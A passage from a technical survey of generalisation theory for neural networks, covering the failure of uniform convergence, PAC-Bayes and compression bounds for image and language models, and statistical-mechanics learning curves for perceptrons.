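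The growth of the bounds with training set size n depends on the training settings, and larger batches give better results. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell like n^(−0.23), though the error fell faster, like n^(−0.44). For a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds barely fell, like n^(−0.066) at best, while the error fell like about n^(−0.35). With 16,384 training images, reducing the batch size raised the bounds by a factor of about 100 while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights, which affects the norms more than the predictions.

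### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

These measurements might reflect only a poor choice of norms, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked how small a uniform convergence bound could be if the theorist knew the distribution and the algorithm exactly. They defined the tightest algorithm-dependent bound as follows.

1. Choose a collection 𝒮 of training sets that has probability at least 1 − δ.
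2. Let H be the set of classifiers that the algorithm outputs on the training sets in 𝒮, and no others.
3. Find the largest value of |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| for any h in H and any S in 𝒮.
4. Choose 𝒮 to make this value as small as possible.

A smaller class would not work, because it would omit some of these outputs, and a bound over it would not apply to the training sets that produce them.

Their example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few signal coordinates and N noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part of the input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 32/N, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on each of the n training examples. Each step adds y times the input to the weights.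 The final signal weights are 2nu, and the final noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The classifier is right about an example if its output times the correct label is positive. With n = 1,000 and a million noise coordinates, this product is as follows:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 4, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The true error is about 0.004%.
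- On a training example, the example's own noise vector is part of the weights and adds about 32. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.
- On a training example whose noise coordinates have been multiplied by −1, those 32 count against the correct label. The total is about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

Let S be the training set, and let S′ be the same set with the noise negated in every example. The classifier h_S learned from S mislabels every example in S′, even though it labels almost every new example correctly. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely to be drawn as S.

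Let 𝒮 be any collection with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/4, and draw a random S. The probability that S lies outside 𝒮 is at most δ, as is the probability for S′, which has the same distribution. With enough noise coordinates, the probability that h_S has a true error above some small ε is also at most δ, and the probability that it gets at least one example in S′ right is at most 2δ/3. These failure probabilities add up to less than 1, so for some S none of the failures happens. For this S, h_S is in H, S′ is in 𝒮, and the gap between true error and error on S′ is at least 1 − ε. The tightest bound is therefore almost 100%.

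The bad samples cannot all go into the fraction δ that the bound is allowed to ignore. Hoeffding's inequality can exclude the samples that are bad for a single classifier, but uniform convergence has to exclude the same samples for all classifiers. Since S′ is bad for h_S and S is bad for h_S′, it would have to exclude at least one sample from almost every such pair. The two samples in a pair are equally likely, so the excluded samples would have about half of the total probability, but δ is at most a quarter.

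A uniform convergence bound can therefore be vacuous even when it is tailored to the distribution. The distribution in this example is fixed and known, and we can even restrict H to classifiers with a true error below ε. The bound is vacuous only because it pairs each of these classifiers with the sample on which its error is highest.

Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a classifier with random weights and must be converted to apply to the original classifier. One conversion, which Neyshabur and colleagues used, gives a bound of nearly 100% in this example. The other main conversion gives a bound of at least about 22%. The theorem does not apply to a PAC-Bayes bound on the randomised classifier itself.

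### Two spheres

A trained neural network can behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point came from. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n.

They built the bad sample by moving each training point straight out or in to the other sphere and switching its label. Because points on both spheres are spread evenly, this sample has the same distribution as an ordinary one. The network mislabelled all of it, even with about 60,000 points. The boundary between the two classes lay between the spheres in most places, but near each training point it bent far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. The argument from the linear example therefore applies to this network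 too.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations whose locations depend on the sample. But the experiment depends on the spheres being close together. When the outer radius was 2, the network classified both the test data and the modified sample perfectly, so there was no bad sample and the proof no longer applied.

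### Do we need a two-sided bound?

Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, object that the bad sample makes a good classifier look bad, while guaranteeing good performance only requires showing that bad classifiers are unlikely to look good on the training data. A one-sided bound on L_D(h) − L_S(h) is enough for that, whereas the theorem concerns the absolute value of the difference. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the limitation but reply that existing proof techniques bound both sides.

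*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that no such theorem could rule out one-sided bounds. If an algorithm has a small true error on nearly all samples, let 𝒮 contain exactly those samples. Every classifier in H then has a small true error, so L_D(h) − L_S(h) is small on every sample. This bound is circular, because choosing 𝒮 requires already knowing that the algorithm works. The theorem therefore leaves open whether someone could prove a useful one-sided bound from less information.

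Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided bound but apply it to a different classifier. They compare the learned classifier h with a surrogate q that behaves similarly but depends less on the details of the sample:

L_D(h) − L_S(h) = [L_D(h) − L_D(q)] + [L_D(q) − L_S(q)] + [L_S(q) − L_S(h)]

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. The other two measure how much the surrogate differs from h on new data and on the training data, and need separate arguments.

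One of their examples has 40-bit inputs, with a label that depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on inputs made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 1,000 training examples, its true error is below one in a billion. But the classifier learned from the flipped inputs gets essentially all of the original sample wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before.

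The surrogate keeps only part of each training input. It redraws the first k bits at random and averages over the resulting classifiers. On average, its true error is the same as the learned classifier's, and its training error is hardly higher. It no longer matches any particular sample closely enough to get the opposite sample wrong. The bound on the average gap is about 0.7% when 20 of the 40 bits are redrawn, and about 0.0005% when 30 are.

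In the linear example above, the obvious surrogate is the classifier without its noise weights. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that this surrogate has a good bound, but that no uniform convergence bound could extend from it to the original classifier. Negrea and colleagues don't dispute this, and use uniform convergence for only one part of the explanation and other arguments for the rest. Applying this approach to a real network would require finding a suitable surrogate and proving that it behaves like the network.

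### Counting only classifiers that fit the data

A third reply is to apply uniform convergence only to interpolating classifiers. In the linear example, h_S makes no errors on S but gets all of S′ wrong, so when S′ is the training set, h_S is no longer in the class. This restriction is standard. The small bound for finite classes with no training errors uses it, as do Valiant's original guarantees.

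Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression, where the labels are numbers and the error is the average squared difference between prediction and label. The labels depend on a few features and include noise with variance σ², so no predictor can have a true error below σ². There are also very many junk features unrelated to the labels. Many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, giving a training error of 0, and the method picks the set with the smallest norm. Its true error approaches σ², the lowest possible value, as n grows, even though it has fitted the noise. A bound that explains this success must also approach σ².

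Two-sided bounds cannot do this. Over all predictors whose weight norm is no larger than the learned predictor's, the largest gap between training error and true error grows without limit. Even over only the predictors that the algorithm outputs on typical samples, the largest gap is at least 3σ². In the simplest case, the labels are pure noise. If the algorithm trains on a copy of the sample with the signs of the junk features reversed, the resulting predictor outputs −y on the original sample wherever the label is y. Its squared error there is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while its true error is σ².

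Restricting the class to interpolating predictors gives exactly the right answer. Among those with weights at most α times as long as the shortest, the largest true error approaches α²σ², so weights that are 10% longer than necessary can raise the error by at most 21%. Short weights and a perfect fit are together enough for this guarantee, though neither is enough alone. The result is also more informative than an analysis of only the shortest solution, because practical training rarely finds that solution exactly.

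Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this from the junk-feature problem to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. For every limit C on the length of the weights that is at least the length of the true weights, every interpolating predictor within the limit satisfies, with high probability,

true error ≤ (1 + γ)·C²·T/n

Here T is the average squared length of an input, and γ is a small quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The constant in front has to be almost exactly 1, because a bound of 2σ² could not show that the error approaches σ². An earlier theorem gave a bound of nearly the same form for much more general data, but Zhou and colleagues report that its proof showed only that the constant was at most 200,000·log³(n).

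These results refute the general claim that uniform convergence can't explain how a predictor generalises after fitting noise. But they concern linear predictors, and the proofs rely on Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the bound should fail for other data, though they leave the question open. Nobody has a bound for deep networks with comparably precise constants.

### What the trained model cannot reveal

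Bartlett and Long proved that no bound based only on the trained model and the number of examples can be reliably tight for the same method, which picks the shortest weights that fit the data. Their result covers any bound on the excess error (the true error minus the lowest error possible) that depends only on the learned weights, the sample size and δ, holds for a broad set of distributions, and grows by at most a constant factor when the sample size doubles. For every such bound, there are quite ordinary distributions, with Gaussian inputs, on which the excess error falls like 1/√n while the bound stays above a fixed constant for most sample sizes.

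The proof compares two data sources. The first never repeats an input. The second draws from a fixed pool of inputs whose size is proportional to n, so many test inputs have already appeared in training. For an input that appeared once in training, the learned predictor outputs its noisy training label. A new label for that input has fresh noise, and the average squared difference between the two labels is twice the noise variance. The excess error on the second source therefore doesn't vanish.

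The learned weights depend only on the distinct inputs and the average label for each. If we merge repeated inputs, average their labels, and adjust the first source's label noise to match, training sets from the two sources have the same distribution, and so do the learned weights. A bound that is valid for the second source must often be large, so it is large just as often for the first, where the method does well.

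This does not contradict the result for interpolating predictors. Koehler and colleagues point out that their bound uses the fact that the training error is zero, which the bounds in the theorem cannot do. Their bound also limits the difference between true and training error, not the excess over the noise level.

Gastpar and colleagues proved a related result for classification. In the overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned classifier can be close to the actual error for all distributions. The argument resembles the one behind the no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly has zero error if it matches the true labelling, but close to 50% error if the labels of all other inputs are set by coin tosses. The bound has the same value in both cases, so it must be far from the actual error in at least one.

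Bounds that also depend on the algorithm, such as stability bounds, help only partly. Gastpar and colleagues found a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how tightly any bound can estimate its error across all distributions. For example, an algorithm that always outputs the same classifier has an error that is easy to estimate, but it learns nothing. Avoiding the trade-off requires assuming something about the distribution.

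### Testing measures on many networks

A measure of generalisation might rank networks correctly even if the bound it comes from is far too large. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different settings. Measures based on norms did poorly, and some tended to be higher for networks that generalised better, especially when the settings that varied were ones that add noise to training. This fits what Nagarajan and Kolter found for small batches. The best measures were based on how much noise the weights could tolerate.

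Because a measure that performs well on average can still fail in some cases, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) examined each measure's worst performance across different kinds of change to the training set-up. Every measure they tested failed completely for at least one kind of change. *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) reports that a small change in the learning rate, or a switch to another variant of stochastic gradient descent, can reverse the direction in which a measure changes as the training set grows, while barely affecting the network's performance.

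More recent bounds use the path that the weights take during training. They cover only the part of weight space that the path visits, and measure the path's complexity by its fractal dimension or other geometric properties. Early versions contained hard-to-compute terms for the statistical dependence between the path and the data. Later versions replace these terms with assumptions about stability, so their usefulness depends on whether real training is stable enough.

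## Do PAC-Bayes and compression bounds explain deep learning?

The finite-class bound divides the tolerated failure probability δ equally among all the classifiers in the class. A neural network can represent so many classifiers that each share is tiny, which makes the bound vacuous. The shares can be unequal, as long as we choose them before seeing the data. Classifiers with larger shares then get smaller bounds, however large the class is. Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that bounds of this kind, some of them decades old, already explain the behaviour of deep networks that many theorists find puzzling.

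### Unequal shares

Let H be a finite or countably infinite class of classifiers. The classifiers that a network can represent form such a class, because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. Before seeing any data, we choose a prior P, which assigns each classifier h in H a non-negative number P(h) so that these numbers sum to at most 1.

1. For one fixed h, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that L_D(h) exceeds L_S(h) by more than ε to exp(−2nε²).
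2. Choose a different ε for each classifier, so that this limit equals δ·P(h).
3. By the union bound, the probability that any classifier exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of the δ·P(h), which is at most δ.

Solving the second step for ε gives the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If every classifier gets an equal share of 1/|H|, this is the finite-class bound. It differs from that bound only in allowing unequal shares, so it still holds for every data distribution and for whichever classifier training selects. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a classifier with a share of 1/1,000 has a margin of 1 percentage point, and one with a share of 10^(−10,000) has a margin of 48 points.

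The prior doesn't have to be true of anything. If training tends to output classifiers with tiny shares, the bound is valid but large.

### Description length

One natural prior favours classifiers that fit in a small file. Fix a way of encoding classifiers as strings of bits, such that no complete file is also the beginning of another. Now toss a fair coin for each bit. The tosses spell out a particular file of K bits with probability 2^(−K), and they can never spell out two different files, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. We can therefore set P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the file for h, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes K(h)·ln 2:

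L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (K(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 examples fits in 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Then K(h)·ln 2 is 5,545, and the gap is at most √(5,545/100,000) ≈ 0.24, ignoring small terms. If the classifier also makes no training errors, the sharper formula for interpolating classifiers limits its true error to about 11%.

The bound on the gap reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A million-parameter network takes up 32 million bits, so it has to be compressed more than 200-fold before the bound is of any use.

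The smallest possible value of K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this in general, but the length of any file that reproduces the classifier is an upper limit, which is enough for a valid bound. The software that reads the file doesn't count towards this length, as long as nobody chose it using the training data. An ordinary file must also record its own length, which adds about 26 bits in this example. Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, measure its training error, store the network as compactly as possible and put the file size into the formula.

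These bounds distinguish true labels from random ones. If a network fits coin-flip labels on all 50,000 training images, anyone with the images and the network's file can recover the labels, so the file can hardly be shorter than 50,000 bits. The bound on the gap between training and test accuracy is therefore at least 59 percentage points, while the actual gap is 50. With true labels, the file can be far smaller, so the bound can be too.

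### From one classifier to many

Often a great many settings of the weights work about equally well, and a file that specifies one of them exactly contains more detail than necessary. A PAC-Bayes bound avoids this cost by applying to a distribution Q over classifiers, from which we draw a fresh classifier for each prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

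average L_D(h) ≤ average L_S(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Both averages are over classifiers drawn from Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws, and measures how far Q is from the prior P. If Q puts all its probability on a single classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound becomes the countable-hypothesis bound with a slightly larger logarithm. If Q is the prior restricted to a region that holds 1/1,000 of the prior probability, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, however little probability the prior gives each classifier in the region.

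The proof uses a different measure of distance between two error rates, kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

1. For one fixed classifier, the average of exp(n·kl(L_S(h)‖L_D(h))) over samples is at most 2√n, whatever the data distribution.
2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds if we also average over classifiers drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P on the actual sample is at most 2√n/δ, except with probability δ.
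3. For any Q, the average of a quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. The average of n·kl(L_S(h)‖L_D(h)) under Q is therefore at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).
4. Because kl is convex, this also limits the kl between the two average errors. Since 2(p − q)² ≤ kl(q‖p), the square-root formula follows.

The third step holds for all Q at once, so we can search for a good Q after seeing the data. We can also skip the last inequality and solve for the error numerically, which gives a much smaller bound when the training error is near zero.

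### The first useful numbers

Langford and Caruana used this method in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended it in 2017 to the networks they had trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They added independent Gaussian noise to every weight, then ran gradient descent on the bound, adjusting the weights and the amount of noise on each. The prior was also Gaussian, centred on the random initial weights. The table shows the errors of the noisy networks.

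| Network | Parameters | KL(Q‖P) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | over 100% |

For the first network, a divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits, slightly less than the kilobyte in the example above. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24%, and solving for the error numerically brings it down to 16.1%. This was a great advance on VC bounds, but the bound is still almost five times the test error. It also covers only the randomised network, which draws new weights for every prediction. The original network had a lower test error, 1.8%, and no guarantee. (Nagarajan and Kolter's negative result for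 PAC-Bayes bounds concerns the conversion back to the original network.)

The divergence is large partly because the prior has to be fixed without the data, so it is far from any trained network. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, instead learn the prior from the training data. They use a differentially private version of stochastic gradient descent, which clips each example's influence on the weights and adds noise. This limits how much information the prior contains about the sample, and they add a corresponding penalty to the bound. They obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with up to 13 million parameters, again in randomised form.

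Other researchers used compression to derive bounds. In 2018 Zhou, Veitch and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds for compressed networks on ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, then rounded the weights to a few allowed values (quantisation). According to Wilson, this gave an upper bound of 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. The bound applies to the network trained and rounded in this way, not to one trained normally.

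### Language models

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but the bounds require one. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) solved this by mixing the model's probabilities with a small amount of uniform guessing. They kept the model's description short by training only a compact correction to the initial weights. In a second paper, they counted individual tokens, rather than whole sequences, as data points and extended the bounds to models with billions of parameters.

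Finzi and colleagues (2025) then derived a bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate its main terms:

true loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is the description length per training token, multiplied by ln 2 (plus a negligible term). Finzi and colleagues quantised the weights to 4 bits each, so with 20 training tokens per weight, C ≈ 4·ln 2/20 ≈ 0.14. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms without Σ come to about 2.0. A loss higher by 2.0 means the model typically gives the correct token about a seventh as much probability. The bound is non-vacuous, because uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8. But the penalty hardly falls as models grow,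 since the description length and the number of training tokens increase in the same proportion.

Qiu and colleagues found a much shorter description by encoding the training process instead of the weights. Their method uses two models, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that trains only on text it generates itself.

1. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
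2. The teacher selects one candidate, by a rule that makes the selected text look like a sample from the teacher.
3. The file records only the candidate's number, and the student trains on that text.

Anyone with the seed, the student's starting weights and the list of numbers can repeat the training and recover the student exactly. Each step adds roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits to the file, which is a small number when the two models nearly agree. The length of the file therefore doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. Producing the file would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its expected length.

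For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to around 1 bit per parameter, which would reduce the 2.0 in the previous calculation to about 0.6. The number of bits per parameter also falls as models grow, so the bound on the gap shrinks too. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit quantisation, even if we assume that rounding the weights does no harm. However, they apply to the student, not to the teacher that learned from real text.

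### Small changes to large models

The tightest bounds of this type in 2026 are for small adjustments to large pretrained models. The pretrained model counts as part of the software that reads the file, so only the adjustment adds to the length of the description.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted models that classify chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. In their most extreme setting, they trained one number for each of the 32 layers of a model with 8 billion parameters and rounded each to 2 bits. The adjustment takes up 80 bits with one 16-bit scale for the whole model, and would take up 576 with a separate scale for every layer. On their smallest data set, with 792 examples, the formula above gives a margin of about 19 points for 80 bits and 50 points for 576.

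On the largest data set, of about 300,000 examples, the error bounds for five models with compact adjustments ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to each weight matrix, took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe, and its bounds were vacuous on every data set. The models with compact adjustments had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. The longest descriptions of the adjustments to the 32-layer model are 528 bits and add only about 2.5 points to the bound at this sample size, so most of the bound is the model's error on the training data.

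Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did the same for a method that trains models to solve problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples its answers at random, so it can give many different answers to the same problem. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model by adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. Once the noise is fixed, the answer depends only on the problem and the model, so the usual proof applies.

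They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA, then trained a much more compact adjustment to imitate the LoRA-trained model and rounded that adjustment's values to five levels. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the unadjusted model and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The guarantee covers the rounded imitator, which kept 84–97% of the LoRA-trained model's accuracy. The LoRA-trained model's own description is again too long to give a useful guarantee.

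These results show that a very small adjustment to a large model can generalise, but the knowledge that makes it work is already in the large model, and the bounds don't explain how that model came to generalise. The bounds also require that the large model wasn't trained on the examples used to compute them, which outsiders can rarely check for public data sets.

### Guarantees for the original network

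Bazinet and colleagues obtain a bound for an unmodified network f by comparing it with a simpler surrogate h that already has a good bound. If f mislabels an input, then either h mislabels it too or the two disagree:

error of f ≤ error of h + rate of disagreement between f and h

Estimating the disagreement rate requires only a modest set of fresh unlabelled inputs. The surrogate can come from PAC-Bayes, compression methods, or sample compression, which gives guarantees for classifiers that depend on only a few of the training examples. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image networks and to two language models that classify product reviews.

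*Escaping Parameter Space* gives an error bound that needs no prior or description length. Göring and colleagues split the training set into five parts and trained five networks, each without one of the parts. On the images left out of each network's training, they measured how often a nearest-neighbour rule applied to the network's last hidden layer was wrong and how often it disagreed with the network. They then used unlabelled images to measure how often each network disagreed with the final one, which was trained on all the data. The three rates, with margins for sampling error, add up to a bound on the final network's error. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100.

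They also found that noise in the weights disrupts the last hidden layer much less than the final step from that layer to a label. This may be one reason PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on adding noise to the weights, are often loose.

However, the low bounds come from held-out labels. Measuring each network's own error on the held-out images would give an even lower bound, and using nearest neighbours only helps to locate the errors. The same is true of the ImageNet result, a bound of 23.1% for a nearest-neighbour rule with a measured error of 20.9%. That rule used about 10,000 held-out images and features from a network that someone else had trained.

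### Wilson's argument

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiment that deep learning requires rethinking generalisation. Wilson replies that it "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on which classifier training selects, and they allow the hypothesis class to be arbitrarily large. Generalisation depends instead on a soft inductive bias, which favours some classifiers without ruling any out.

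His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with a penalty of 2^j·wⱼ² on each coefficient wⱼ. The penalty on the coefficient of x²⁰ is about a million times the penalty on the constant. If the data lie on a straight line, many such polynomials fit them perfectly, but the penalty favours the line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher terms to fit it perfectly. It therefore behaves like the networks in the random-label experiment, though people don't generally think polynomials need a new theory.

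In a related experiment, Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with a penalty that increased with the power of x. He fitted them to between 10 and 100 points from curves of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two on every curve and at every sample size. A hard limit on the degree helps when data are scarce and the curve is simple but hurts otherwise. The penalty removes the need to choose between a low and a high degree.

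The second example is a Gaussian process, a method that puts a probability distribution on functions and updates it with the data. The version Wilson uses is equivalent to a model with infinitely many parameters. On CIFAR-10 with some labels altered, it fits all the training labels and still does reasonably well on new images. As more labels are altered, its performance on new images gets steadily worse. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability the method gave to the training labels before seeing them, also falls. It corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, so the bound gets worse too.

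Wilson takes the same approach to double descent, the tendency of test error to fall, rise and then fall again as a model grows. In the second descent, larger models have about the same training error as smaller ones but compress better, and the bounds fall with the test error.

### What remains to be explained

Much of this is convincing, because the bounds in this section often change in the right direction. They increase when labels are random, and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments they fall as language models grow. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, then rose as the model began to memorise. Nagarajan's standard is that an explanatory bound should follow the actual generalisation gap. By that standard, these bounds are better explanations than the spectral-norm bounds, which grew with more data.

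Each bound guarantees that a classifier has low true error if it has low training error and a short description. It doesn't explain why training finds such a classifier, or why one exists for photographs and text. The bound holds for every distribution, so it applies equally to photographs with natural labels and photographs with random labels. The two cases differ in the bound only through their training error and description length, which we measure after training. The bound can certify that a classifier has low error, but to explain why it generalises, we would also want to know why its description is short.

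The polynomial doesn't show where a neural network's preference for simple solutions comes from, because Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for low powers into the penalty, and nobody writes such a preference into a neural network. Wilson cites evidence from Goldblum and colleagues (2024) that both neural networks and real-world data favour low Kolmogorov complexity, and that the bias is stronger in larger models. He suggests that simple solutions may take up most of the space of weights that fit the data, but says it is an open question why the bias is stronger in larger models.

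File size also depends on how well we compress. Qiu and colleagues' method gives far shorter descriptions than quantisation, so a large bound may only mean that nobody has found a good encoding yet. The choice of programming language matters too. Wilson points out that changing it alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translation program, typically kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But with 50,000 images, a single kilobyte already allows a gap of 24 percentage points.

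A test set is usually better if the only goal is to certify a network's error. Dziugaite and Roy could certify their original networks to within about half a percentage point using 10,000 test images, while their PAC-Bayes bounds were 13 to 19 points above the test errors of the randomised networks. Lamb and colleagues argue that their approach is useful when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside. But even with 792 examples, holding out a fifth gives a margin of about 10 points by Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 19 for the 80-bit description. Holding out examples leaves fewer for training, which matters more for methods that need many examples than for one that adjusts 32 numbers.

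Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, acknowledge the same trade-off. They bound the loss of a trained language model by counting the internal features it uses, which a second network identifies. They concede that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound on the same held-out data, but say that it would offer "no structural insight". However, the language model is already fixed when they collect those data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies however many features the model uses. The number of features therefore cannot explain why the model's held-out loss is close to its true loss.

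## How is typical generalisation calculated?

The PAC-Bayes and compression bounds depend on measurements of a trained network. Starting in the late 1980s, physicists and computer scientists tried to calculate errors before training. They chose a data source simple enough to analyse and worked out the typical error, which is close to the error of nearly every classifier that fits the training data. Their methods came from statistical mechanics, which predicts how a gas behaves by counting the possible arrangements of its molecules, but the main argument needs only the counting.

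*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) avoids the worst case over classifiers by studying the Gibbs algorithm, which picks at random among the classifiers that fit the data. If the true rule is also drawn at random from the class, no method can do much better. The best possible prediction for a new input is a majority vote among the classifiers that fit. If a share q of these predicts "yes", the vote is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q), and a random pick is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most twice as high.

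### Counting the survivors

A perceptron is a linear classifier that labels an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of N weights. In the teacher-student problem, one perceptron, called the teacher, supplies the labels, and the learner chooses a student from all perceptrons of the same kind. Suppose each weight is +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible students, and inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) works through this case.

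A student survives if it labels all n training examples correctly. Four steps give the average number of survivors with true error ε.

1. If a student differs from the teacher in j weights, the angle θ between their weight vectors satisfies cos θ = 1 − 2j/N. The two perceptrons disagree only on inputs that lie between their boundaries, so ε = θ/π.
2. The number of such students is C(N,j), the number of ways to choose j weights out of N. Its logarithm is the entropy at that error.
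3. Each of them survives n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^n.
4. Multiplying the number of students by this probability gives the average number of survivors.

For N = 100 the results are:

| Weights that differ | True error | Number of students | Average survivors, 100 examples | Average survivors, 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 100 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 20.5% | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1,900 | 0.02 |
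| 25 | 33.3% | 2.4 × 10^23 | 600,000 | 0.0009 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0 × 10^29 | 0.08 | practically 0 |

After 100 examples, most survivors have an error of about 33%. Far more students have an error of 50%, but hardly any of them survive. Students with an error of 6% survive more easily, but there are only 100 of them. After 150 examples, an average of about 0.3 students other than the teacher survive across all error levels. Usually only the teacher is left, so any method that fits the data has a true error of zero.

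### The sudden drop

For large N, the outcome depends only on the ratio α = n/N, the number of examples per weight. The logarithm of the average number of survivors with error ε, divided by N, approaches

s(ε) + α·ln(1 − ε), where s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2)) and H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The number of survivors grows exponentially with N where this expression is positive and shrinks to zero where it is negative. Most survivors have the error at which the expression is largest. At α = 1.448, the expression becomes negative for every ε above zero, and the typical error drops from about 25.5% straight to zero.

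Too few students are close to the teacher for the error to shrink gradually. A student with a small error ε differs from the teacher in about 2.5ε²N weights, so the entropy shrinks roughly like ε². The survival term αε shrinks only like ε, so it outweighs the entropy for students very close to the teacher.

Haussler and colleagues use this count to derive a guarantee. By the union bound, the probability that at least one student with an error above ε survives is at most the average number of such survivors. The earlier bound for interpolating classifiers in a finite class uses the same step, but treats all 2^N students as if their errors were only just above ε. For large N, that earlier bound is ln 2/α. The table compares the typical error with both guarantees.

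| Examples per weight (α) | Typical error | Guarantee from counting at each error level | Distribution-free guarantee, ln 2/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 67% | over 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 69% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 43% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 26% | 32% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 7% |

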